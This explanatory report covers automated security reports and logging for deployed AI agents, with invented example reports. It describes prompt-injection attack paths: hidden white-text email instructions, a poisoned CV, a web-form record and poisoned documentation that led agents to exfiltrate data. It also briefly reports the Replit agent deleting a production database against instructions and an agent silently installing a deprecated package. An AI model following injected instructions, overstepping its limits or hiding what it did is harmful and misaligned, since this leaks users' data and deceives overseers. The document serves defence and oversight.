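# Automated security audit reports for deployed AI agents: what to put in them and how to use them for oversight

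## What a periodic security report on an AI agent is

A periodic security report on an AI agent is a document that software compiles on a schedule, such as weekly, from the agent's logs, settings and test results. A person then reviews it. The document mainly reports how many attacks on the agent were attempted, which ones a control stopped, which got through, and how much of the agent's activity nobody could see. Agents need a separate report because an attacker can redirect one with ordinary written text, which virus scanners and firewalls aren't designed to stop.

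### Agents and tool calls

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. In its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) also requires an agent to plan over several steps and update its state or memory based on the results of its actions. The tools matter most for security, so this report defines an agent simply as a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools.

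A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a program called a harness, which gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. If a user asks an assistant to move a meeting to Thursday, the model writes a structured request that names the calendar tool and the new date. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request or its final answer. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments and its result. A trace is the ordered record of a whole session, from the user's words to the last result. Since every action passes through the harness, the Forum's brief treats the harness as the natural place for logging and enforcement.

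### Prompt injection

That loop is vulnerable because whatever a tool returns is added to the same text as the user's instructions, and the model may act on it.

In a direct prompt injection, a user types an instruction meant to override the agent's rules. In a harmless case, a customer might tell a shop's AI assistant to forget its rule to discuss only deliveries and write a limerick. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in content that the agent reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. Similarly, anyone who knows an employee's email address can try to instruct that employee's mail assistant by sending an email.

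David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to challenge the comparison many web developers make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's mail reach the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions, or they can label outside text. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither fully separates instructions from data. Lists of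 forbidden phrases work less well, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a full cure, and that security teams should manage it as a lasting risk.

CaMeL, a design described in the Forum's brief, partly answers this pessimism. It turns the user's command into code in a restricted language and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. Rules in the interpreter then determine what outside data may influence, regardless of how the model interprets that data. But the guarantee comes from the interpreter, and the model itself is as easy to confuse as before. According to the brief, such fixed controls also may not, on their own, strike the balance developers want between security and usefulness. Most deployers will therefore still have some risk to monitor.

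Real incidents now support the concern. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, catalogued plausible threats in the 2025 edition of its survey of agent security. The 2026 edition is *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the new edition links nearly every category of agent risk to known vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports, and OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of top risks for agents.

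The article's evidence does not fully support its headline. The figure of six out of ten is a share of the kinds of risk, not of incidents. One of the worst cases in the article began differently. In March 2026 an automated attacker stole a publishing credential and released backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package on which dozens of agent frameworks depend, and users downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in three hours. Most of the material also concerns coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, so a firm with a mail assistant cannot use the article to estimate its own risk.

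OWASP's separate 2026 list of risks for language-model applications again ranks prompt injection first, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. OWASP (2026) states that the list draws on thousands of real incidents. In a comment that accompanied the announcement, Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on the third-ranked risk, "excessive agency", which means that an agent has more power than its task requires. The two risks are connected because an agent's permissions determine how much harm a prompt injection can do.

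### One poisoned mail, from arrival to attempted action

In a hypothetical case, a firm of 400 people gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail and documents and send mail for them. A message arrives that looks like a supplier's newsletter. It ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant that reads it to find recent messages about contracts and forward them to an outside address.

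The firm's mail server handles the message before the assistant does. Its filter can reject or quarantine the message, and its log records the sender, the time and the verdict. But the filter checks for malware, bad links and forged senders, not for a polite sentence in white type, so the message reaches an employee's inbox.

The next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail, and the trace begins with that request. The model calls the mail-reading tool, the harness checks that it may open this mailbox, and the tool returns the messages, including the white text. The firm can place a detector, software that flags content or actions as a likely injection, between that result and the model. If the detector withholds the message, the log should keep the flag, the text that caused it and the decision. The harness can also remove privileges at this point. David C cites a rule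 from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should hold only a party's privileges while it processes information from that party. A stranger cannot send mail from the employee's account, so the assistant should not be able to either while it reads a stranger's mail.

If the detector misses the line, the outcome depends on the model. Its training may lead it to ignore the instruction and write the summary. The controls then have nothing to block, and the trace contains the odd text and an ordinary answer. The attempt won't be counted unless somebody examines that text later. Some developers add classifiers that examine the model's internal activations, or software that audits its written reasoning, and either can raise a separate flag.

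If the model follows the line instead, it next requests a mailbox search for contracts. A permission check will probably allow this, because searching the mailbox is part of the assistant's job. But the trace records the search terms, which have nothing to do with summarizing unread mail, so a detector that compares actions with the user's request can catch the mismatch.

The agent then calls the sending tool, with the outside address as an argument. The firm's most dependable controls belong at this step, because they work without recognising an attack. They can be a list of approved recipients, a network rule that keeps data from leaving, or a request for the employee's confirmation. The log should record the call, its arguments, and the rule that refused it or the person who approved it. Refused calls are worth reviewing even when nothing leaked. David C points out that an attacker will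 probably have to refine the attack, so failed calls may expose an early attempt. Researchers have studied this step much less than the input. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% dealt with vulnerabilities at the input, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with weaknesses at the point of action, such as misuse of tools.

The attack depends on a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The invented assistant has all three. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Help Net Security also describes, it could have only two of them unless a human approves.

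A report would list a block when a control refuses to let content reach the agent or to let an action run. Both the detector and the sending tool can produce one, and the difference matters to the reader. If the detector withheld the mail, the model never processed the instruction. If the sending tool refused, the model had already followed the attacker's instruction, and only that one control prevented a leak.

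An injection can also span more than one session. The Forum's brief warns that an agent may store hostile text in its memory and act on it much later, and Hossain and colleagues note that the effects may stay invisible until the agent has taken many intermediate steps. The mail may then appear in Monday's trace and the attempt to send in Thursday's, so somebody has to connect the two.

### Reports, alerts, audits and tests

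A firm that runs an agent may already have several kinds of check on it. They overlap, and people often confuse them.

| Check | What it covers | When it happens | What it could reveal at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic security report | Logs, settings and test results for a whole period | On a schedule | Similar poisoned mails to several employees across the week |
| Live alert | A single event | Within seconds or minutes | The refused attempt to forward contracts |
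| Configuration audit | Settings and permissions | On a schedule or after a change | The assistant's freedom to write to any outside address |
| Test before release | Responses to prepared attacks | Before launch or an update | The share of test attacks that succeed |
| Outside audit | Controls, logs and the reports themselves | By arrangement with an independent party | Tools that the firm's logs leave out |

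A periodic report cannot replace alerts. According to Help Net Security, DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to report major incidents within four hours, and NIS2, the EU's wider cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours. A firm that first learns of a leak from a weekly report has missed both deadlines. The report adds a view across many events, including alerts that somebody dismissed and parts of the system that raised none.

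A configuration audit can find serious weaknesses in an agent's setup, but its results don't show how often the agent was attacked that week. It makes sense to include the audit's findings in the periodic report, and software for such checks already exists.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use. They also observe that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will respond to a new kind of attack three months later.

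### Who writes the report and who reads it

The deployer, the organisation that offers the agent to users, is the obvious author of the report. Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users. It expects deployers to monitor unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. A model's developer usually doesn't know the firm's mailbox rules or whom its assistant may write to. Software can gather the figures, but a named person in the deployer's security team should be accountable for them.

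The report's main reader is whoever owns the risk and has the authority to narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, who may well be outside the security team. OWASP argues that when a system acts autonomously on live data, safety and security can no longer belong to separate teams. It cites a 2025 incident at Replit in which a coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same permissions, so the people who run the service need the report for the same reason the security team does.

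### What NIST found, and what no standard yet settles

This division of labour is reasonable, but NIST's publication makes clear that it is not agreed. Rao and colleagues, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants. (They put the total at over 250, although these figures add up to 216.) They also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87, with a cutoff in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The resulting report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, summarizes expert opinion and does not measure how well anyone's monitoring works.

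The map has six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

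A periodic security report belongs mainly to the fourth category, but it also depends on operational monitoring, where participants complained that logs were scattered across distributed systems. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion. The only barrier that Rao and colleagues list as specific to security is deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself, which is a different problem from a hostile email. They discuss incident reporting and information sharing under challenges common to all six categories.

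Participants left open several questions that apply directly to the weekly report. They asked who should do the monitoring, who is responsible for fixing incidents, and who can act if the monitoring finds something. They also asked how often it should happen, and whether it should follow a schedule or be triggered by events. A firm with both live alerts and a weekly report is in effect doing both, but nothing in the publication shows that a weekly report is better than a daily or monthly one.

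One of Rao and colleagues' participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit. Another asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance so often fails. Rao and colleagues leave the first question open, but the second suggests a workable answer, which is that the deployer does its own monitoring, while an audit requires someone independent to check that work, including the periodic reports.

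They also note a general lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Judging by public announcements up to early October 2026, no organization has yet issued a standard for periodic security reports on agents.

The closest existing work is about logging. ISO says ISO/IEC 24970 covers capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, and lists it as under publication. A European draft, EN 18229-1, is slightly more relevant to people who read reports, since its topics include events for deployers to monitor, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that neither text was final. Both cover the logs a report would draw on, but even a complete event log doesn't determine which figures a person should see each week.

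Other efforts address agents more directly. In September 2026 OWASP announced the donation to the project of the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcement while an agent runs. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported that NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February, and the law firm Pillsbury lists monitoring, logging and incident response among the topics of a request for comments that closed on 9 March. In May CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting agents carefully, but such guidance is advisory and sets no common format. For now, each deployer must choose its own report contents and definitions, so two firms that each report a hundred blocked attacks may have counted different things.

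## What the report should contain, with a filled-in example

There is no standard to copy, so a deployer can choose the report's contents by working backwards from the decisions it has to support. This gives eleven parts, which fit on one page.

### An invented report for one week

The example covers one week of the mail-and-documents assistant at the 400-person firm. The firm and the figures are imaginary. The firm runs two detectors. An input detector checks outside content before the model reads it, and an action check compares the agent's tool calls with the user's request.

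*Invented example. Weekly security report: mail-and-documents assistant, 9–15 November 2026*

| Part | Question | Entry for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and coverage | How much did the logs see? | Logs covered 5,820 of 6,000 sessions (97%). The other 180 left no trace. |
| Changes to model, prompt, tools and permissions | Is this still the agent that the firm tested? | Model and permissions: no change. Prompt: one edit, by IT on Tuesday. Tools: the file converter kept its version number, but four of its packages changed. |
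| Content read | How much material could have carried an attack? | 200,000 outside items: mail, attachments, invitations, shared files and web pages. |
| Flags, confirmed attempts and blocks | What did attackers try, and what stopped them? | The input detector flagged and withheld 838 items. Reviewers confirmed 38 of them as injections, from 6 campaigns. The action check found 1 more, a calendar invitation. |
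| Actions that ran | What did the agent do for an attacker? | After reading the invitation, the agent searched one user's documents. The action check stopped the outside mail it tried to send next. |
| Human approvals and overrides | What did people allow? | Staff approved 231 of 240 requests to send outside mail. 12 standing approvals are in force, 2 of them new. IT released 3 withheld items. |
| Seeded tests | Does the input detector still catch known attacks? | It flagged 95 of 100. The figures above exclude these tests. |
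| Detector faults | When were the checks not working? | The input detector failed for 40 minutes on Wednesday, and 310 items reached the agent unchecked. A later scan flagged none of them. |
| Open findings | What has nobody fixed yet? | The assistant can write to any outside address if the user approves (open for 5 weeks; owner: head of IT). The calendar invitation (new; owner: security lead). |
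| What is unknown | What can these figures not show? | What happened in the 180 unlogged sessions. How many attacks both checks missed. Whether the code of the web-search tool changed, since its supplier hosts it. |
| Decisions requested | What must the reader decide? | By 18 November: whether to stop the assistant from reading invitations from outside the firm. By 20 November: whether to limit outside mail to approved recipients. |

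### Coverage and changes

Coverage comes first because every figure below it applies only to the sessions covered. The 39 confirmed attempts come from 5,820 of the week's 6,000 sessions. The total of 6,000 has to come from a source other than the traces, such as the harness's count of sessions started. Otherwise the missing sessions would be left out of both numbers, and coverage would always look complete. If the firm knows why sessions are missing, the entry should give the cause, because a crash that lost 180 sessions at random is less worrying than a gap that covers one department or one tool.

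The entry on changes shows whether the firm's earlier tests still apply. A new model or a reworded prompt can change how the agent responds to an attack, and a new permission can change how much damage the attack does.

The report should also identify who made each change, because the agent may have made it itself. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how this could happen. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat services. Its model could edit settings through a tool, except for sensitive ones on a list that developers maintained by hand. The list didn't keep up as settings were added, so a hijacked model with access to the tool could save unsafe changes, for example to the settings for running commands or forwarding credentials.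 At the invented firm, a prompt edit that is routine when IT makes it would be an incident if the assistant made it.

### The tool inventory

Tools need more space in the report than the model or the prompt, because they change more often and other people control them. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools in a common format called the Model Context Protocol. Agents may also load skills, which are files of written instructions for a type of task.

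The security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its *Plug and Pray* report, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It looked for suspicious MCP servers, skills, and packages on npm and PyPI, the main public registries of JavaScript and Python code. Of the MCP servers it flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which usually means hostile instructions in a tool's own description, and 16% ran code during installation or import. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code during installation or import, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would probably miss many of these components.

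Ox calculated the 22% from the servers it had already flagged, not from all MCP servers, and the article doesn't give the number of flagged servers. The study is therefore better evidence of what a hostile tool looks like than of how often a firm will encounter one.

Its findings about control apply more directly to a weekly report. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code. Ox suggests that security teams ask who controls each tool, whether they can verify its code, and whether they would know if the code changed. The inventory can record the answers in columns next to the tool's name and permissions. For a tool hosted by its supplier, the answer to the last two questions will often be no, so the invented report lists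 the web-search tool under what is unknown.

Ox also found that 82%, presumably of the flagged servers, were already malicious in the first version it observed. A report that listed only changes would miss such a tool, because there was never a clean version to compare it with. Listing tools without their changes isn't enough either, because TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. The full inventory should therefore be available with the report, and the one-page version should mark both new and changed tools.

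A tool can change even when its version number doesn't. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a case that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found in the company's lab. An administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages, although nobody had touched its configuration. The differences affected 23 of its 69 packages, including the cryptography library. The program that launched the server had skipped the project's list of exact package versions and fetched the packages afresh whenever it rebuilt the environment.

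Corelight then froze five servers so that they could not fetch anything new. Over the next two weeks the assistants started them 457 times, and each server's packages still matched the list from the day of installation. But freezing can leave packages out of date. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. The inventory should therefore hold a fingerprint of everything a tool installs and the date of its last update. With a fingerprint, the invented firm could notice the four changed packages in its file converter.

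The tool list also has to come from what the agent actually loads. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a Glow Labs study of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of those sessions, the agent seems to have taken the package's name from its training data. The agent launches such a server directly, so the server doesn't appear in any dependency file or in the company's software inventory. One agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Glow Labs studied only sessions with this problem, so its figures don't show how common the problem is. The invented mail assistant can't install its own tools, but a firm with coding agents should expect its tool list to grow without anyone deciding to add to it.

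Even a tool's address can become a risk. Ox's earlier study of MCP registries, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, examined 5,095 hostnames and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. Some of these were for sale, so a stranger could buy one and impersonate the tool that used to be there. An automatic check of each address before the report goes out would find the dead ones.

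### From outside content to actions

The number of items read lets readers judge the attack figures in proportion. Thirty-eight confirmed attempts in a week mean a much higher attack rate if the agent read 2,000 items than if it read 200,000. The tools fetched 200,000 items, but the model read slightly fewer because the detector withheld 838 of them.

An item should count as "outside" if someone outside the firm could have written it, even if the firm stores it in its own systems. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026) describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. Hostile instructions arrived through a web form and were saved in an internal customer record. When an employee asked the assistant to process the record, it followed the instructions, queried sensitive records and sent data out through an image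 URL. A firm that counted only mail and web pages as outside would have treated that customer record as its own data.

The next entry separates flags, confirmed attempts and blocks. The input detector flagged 838 items, and reviewers judged 38 of them to be real injections. The firm should set the rules for this count in advance. The assistant was also denied 800 harmless items, perhaps including a colleague's article about prompt injection. The number of campaigns matters because one attacker can send the same message to thirty people. The entry should also name the control behind each block, since the mail that the action check stopped came much closer to causing harm than the 838 withheld items.

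The entry on actions that ran deserves the most attention. It should include actions that the controls allowed, because an attack can succeed without triggering a refusal. In ContextCrush, another case in the same article, a developer asks a coding assistant for help, and the assistant fetches documentation from a poisoned library. The documentation contains hidden instructions to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. The developer sees only ordinary coding help. If every tool call was within the assistant's permissions, a report that listed only blocked actions would have been empty.

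In the invented week, the assistant's permissions also covered the document search. The report includes the search because the action check connected it to the invitation. The traces contain no evidence that data left the firm, but the finding stays open until someone checks what the search returned.

### Approvals, tests and faults

Staff at the invented firm approved 96% of the requests to send outside mail. Nearly all the requests may have been sensible, or staff may have stopped reading them. The report alone can't show which, but a reviewer can ask employees about a few of the approvals.

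Standing approvals need their own figure, since one click can authorise actions that the user never sees. Ox tested this with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the older model Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server asked for access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour. The report should therefore state what each standing approval covers, who gave it and when it expires.

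An override is a person's decision to set aside a control. IT's release of three withheld items counts as an override because it lets the assistant read text that the detector had withheld. Overrides are often right, since most flags in this example were false, but a firm that records who made them and why can find the wrong ones later.

The attack figures exclude seeded tests. If the firm had included them, the report would have shown 933 flags and 133 confirmed attempts, and most of those attempts would have been the firm's own tests. The result of 95 out of 100 applies to imitation attacks that the firm wrote, so it helps estimate how many real attacks the detector missed only to the extent that real attacks resemble the tests.

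When a detector fails, a chart of its flags can make the outage look like a quiet period. The input detector, for example, flagged nothing during the 40 minutes it was down on Wednesday. The fault entry should give the time, the number of items that passed unchecked, and whether anyone scanned them afterwards. The report should also show whether the agent continues to read outside content when a detector stops. The agent at the invented firm did continue, and someone should have made that choice deliberately.

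### Findings, unknowns and requests

Open findings stay in the report each week until somebody fixes them or accepts the risk, so each one needs an owner and an age. A configuration audit found five weeks earlier that the assistant could write to any outside address. Without an age, that finding would look new every Monday.

The report should list unknowns separately because readers tend to take a missing number for a zero. Some unknowns are gaps that the firm can close, such as the 180 sessions without traces. Others come from how agents work. According to Noma Security research reported by Help Net Security, a firm can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back. With a skill, the firm can log when the agent loads the instructions, but not how they influence the model afterwards. If the agent then deletes a file, linking the deletion to a line in the skill is largely guesswork.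 A report that names a cause in such a case should mark it as a judgement.

The page ends with requests for decisions, which are its purpose. A request such as "Improve calendar security" is too vague to act on. In the invented report, the owner is asked whether to stop the assistant from reading outside invitations, and a date is given. The owner can say no, in which case the next report should record that the firm has accepted the risk.

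### What existing OpenClaw reports cover

Several tools already produce security reports for OpenClaw, some on a schedule. These reports are useful, but they mostly describe settings and the state of the machine.

The operator runs OpenClaw's built-in audit from the command line. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the audit checks who may message the agent, whether commands run in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and whether outsiders can reach powerful tools. It also warns when a plugin no longer matches its installation record, which covers part of the report's entry on changes. None of the checks on that page counts the injections the agent read or examines the actions it took.

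An operator can suppress an audit finding that they have accepted. This removes it from the active summary, but a notice that suppressions exist always remains, and the full finding stays in the machine-readable output. A weekly report should treat accepted risks the same way.

Its repair option needs more care. *explain openclaw*, an unofficial guide, notes that the command makes its repairs before it runs the audit, so the findings show the system after the repair. Suppose a chat group was open to strangers from Monday to Friday and the operator ran the repair on Saturday. The findings would not show this exposure, and a reader would need the separate list of repairs to learn about it.

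The *openclaw-security-practice-guide*, from the security company SlowMist, instructs the agent to set up a nightly audit with 13 metrics. The audit reports healthy results as well as problems, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a pass. Its metrics cover more activity than OpenClaw's own audit does. *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, a third-party adaptation by ara.so, lists changes to important files, new skills, suspicious processes, remote-login settings, scheduled jobs, use of administrator commands, and programs that listen for network connections. *OpenClaw Security Guide*, a version republished by huamu668, also includes a search for environment variables whose names suggest secrets.

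These checks can find what an attack left behind. A scheduled job that nobody remembers creating might come from a prompt injection, for example. But the check wouldn't identify the mail or web page that caused it, and none of the metrics named there counts attempted or blocked attacks. SlowMist acknowledges in its guide that the nightly audit finds anomalies only afterwards and can't undo the damage. The guide also assumes a personal Linux server with a single user, not a shared assistant for 400 people. The data for a fuller report may exist, since Penligent's guide, which builds on SlowMist's, lists audit logs among the controls that operate while the agent works.

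The version from ara.so also shows how a healthy result can mislead. Its sample script lists skill files that changed in the past day, then prints "HEALTHY: Skills directory monitored" whatever it found, even if the skills directory doesn't exist. Reporting healthy results is a good rule only if each result depends on what the check finds.

The company Prompt Security offers a watchdog that runs OpenClaw's standard and deeper audits every night at 23:00 and summarises the findings. It sends the summary as a direct message, and also by email if the operator sets an address. The audit checks configuration, so the summary doesn't record attacks. The sample report lists unencrypted keys, outdated dependencies and a file with weak permissions.

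The sample has two flaws that a deployer should avoid copying. It puts a tick next to the deeper audit's line even though that line includes a critical finding. It also recommends running OpenClaw's automatic repair for outdated dependencies, but OpenClaw's current page doesn't list dependency updates among the repairs.

| Part of the report | OpenClaw's audit | SlowMist's nightly audit | Prompt Security's watchdog |
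|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and coverage | Settings checked, not sessions seen | 13 metrics, not sessions seen | Host, time and number of checks |
| Changes | Plugins that differ from their records | Changed files and new skills | What OpenClaw's audit finds |
| Content read, flags, confirmed attempts and blocks | None | None among the named metrics | None |
| Actions that ran | None | Indirect signs, such as new scheduled jobs | None |
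| Approvals and overrides | Suppressed findings only | None among the named metrics | Suppressed findings only |
| Seeded tests | None | A separate test guide, outside the nightly audit | None |
| Detector faults | Failures of its own scans | None among the named metrics | Errors in the deeper audit |
| Open findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is unknown | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |
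| Decisions requested | Suggested fixes | None among the named metrics | Suggested fixes |

The middle of the table, which covers attacks, is nearly empty. A firm that runs OpenClaw can paste the audit's results into the open findings and the entry on changes, but it will have to build the rest from its own traces and detectors.

### Scores and headline counts

Some tools reduce their findings to one number. Carapace, an auditor described in CoChat's *Carapace For OpenClaw*, starts at 100 and deducts 25 points for each critical finding, 10 for a high one, 5 for a medium one and 2 for a low one. A score from 75 to 89 earns a B. An OpenClaw installation whose only fault is that it requires no authentication would therefore score 75 and get a B, which most people would take to mean that the system is in decent shape.

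The score is also hard to check. The sample on CoChat's page lists four critical findings, two high and two medium, for total deductions of 130 points, yet it shows a score of 30 out of 100. It lists 55 points as recoverable through automatic repairs, although the findings marked as fixable are worth 100. The sample may be only an illustration, and the software may calculate correctly, but a reader could not reconcile the sample's score with its findings. Carapace's exit code, the number that the program returns when it finishes, is a better signal because it is 2 for a critical finding, regardless of how many points remain.

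Scores have some value because busy managers read them and notice when they fall. A score can also show progress on a fixed list of settings. *Equipping Your OpenClaw with a Suit of Armor* describes applying SlowMist's guide and reports that the score rose from 4.9 to 7.4. That may be a useful record of hardening work, but it doesn't show whether anyone attacked the agent or succeeded.

The problem gets worse when a score combines settings with activity. If the invented firm averaged its 97% coverage and its 95% on seeded tests, it would report 96 out of 100 for a week in which the assistant obeyed a stranger's calendar invitation. Changing the weights wouldn't fix this, because good coverage doesn't compensate for a harmful action.

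A bare "pass" result has the same weakness as a score. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that spreads password-stealing software through copies of skills and plug-ins for coding agents. Researchers at AIR Security found one infected skill still available in a public directory, although three automated security services had passed it. A report that recorded only "3 of 3 scanners passed" would have reassured its reader about malware. A more useful report would record what each scanner looked for and which version of the skill it examined.

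Headline counts of blocks also mislead. The invented report could claim "838 attacks blocked", but 800 of those items were harmless. If the firm made the detector more sensitive and it withheld 1,600 harmless items instead of 800, the count would rise to 1,638 even though the detector stopped no more attacks. If the detector broke down for the whole week, the count would be zero. The count can also rise because one attacker sent more copies of the same email. A manager who sees only the count can't tell which of these happened or whether an attack got through.

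The most informative opening for the invented report would describe the worst thing that happened in a sentence or two. For that week it could read: "One attack got past the input detector. The assistant searched an employee's documents and then tried to send an email, but the action check stopped it. We have no traces for 180 sessions."

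## What the agent's logs must record

Nearly every figure in the weekly report starts as a count of log entries. If the harness doesn't record where an input came from or who approved an action, nobody can reliably add those facts later, so a firm should choose its log fields before it needs them. A field is worth keeping if it helps a reviewer work out what the attacker wrote, what the agent did next, or whether anything left the firm.

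Ordinary application logs often leave out what prompted an agent's action. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, report that such logs may capture an agent's last request to another service but not the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. They wrote the article for Datadog, which sells monitoring for this problem, but the calendar invitation shows the same gap. A log of the refused mail alone would show that the assistant tried to write to a stranger, but not why.

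### The entry for the refused mail

The fictional firm's harness writes an entry for each step of a session. This one covers the assistant's attempt to send an email after it had read the invitation and searched the employee's documents.

*Invented example. One log entry, mail-and-documents assistant*

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC, by the harness's clock |
| Session and step | Session 3127, step 6 |
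| User | Employee 214, who asked which meetings she had the next day |
| Agent | Mail-and-documents assistant, under its own account |
| Versions | Model: release of 3 September. Prompt: version 18, of 10 November |
| Inputs so far | A: the employee's request (trusted). B: a calendar invitation from an outside sender (untrusted). C: results of the document search at step 4 (internal, confidential) |
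| Tool call | Send mail to an outside address. The harness stores the text separately, with its fingerprint here |
| Result | Refused |
| Detectors | Input detector 2.3 gave B a score of 0.31 and flags items from 0.80. Action check 1.4 flagged the call as unrelated to the request |
| Block or approval | Blocked by the action check. The harness did not ask the employee to approve |
| Effect on the outside system | None found. The mail server received no message for this call (linked entry, 09:15) |
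| Chain | Entry 48,211, with the hash of entry 48,210 |

The harness supplies the time because the attacker controls any date inside the invitation. Existing logs record time poorly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions through an automatic rule checker. The recordings never included timestamps and rarely included approvals, so the checker couldn't tell an approved action from an unapproved one. Its general rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless sessions.

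The user and the agent need separate identities. If an agent searches documents with an employee's credentials, the document store lists the search under her name, and a reviewer can't tell which of them made it.

The log should record the detector's score even when the detector flags nothing. With the invitation's score of 0.31 on file, the firm can later work out which threshold would have caught it and how many harmless items that threshold would also have withheld. The log should also record the detector's version, because a new release may score the same text differently.

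An entry for an approved action should contain the approver's name, a fingerprint of exactly what they approved, and the number of times the agent has used the approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) shows why in tests of a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. An early version verified only the description of an action, so an attacker could get one file approved and then swap in another. A later version stopped only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals until Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Even without an attacker, an agent that crashes and retries may carry out the same approved payment twice.

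### Where each input came from

The label "untrusted" on the invitation is its provenance, a record of where the content came from and how far the firm trusts the source. The harness should attach this label when the tool returns the content. It can't take the label from the text, because an attacker can write "Source: HR department" at the top of an email. In a study by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line like this defeated a simple provenance check in most of the sessions the check would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each result to the tool call that requested it.

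*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists further details to record. For a document the agent retrieves, these are its identifier, its rank in the search results, its author or connector, its age, and a hash of the passage the model read. If the document later changes, the hash lets a reviewer show that the model saw a different version. For a tool's result, the paper suggests recording whether it has the expected format, because a paragraph of commands in a field that should contain "true" or "false" is suspicious whatever its wording. It also recommends recording where in the prompt the harness placed outside text, because a model is more likely to follow instructions near the end.

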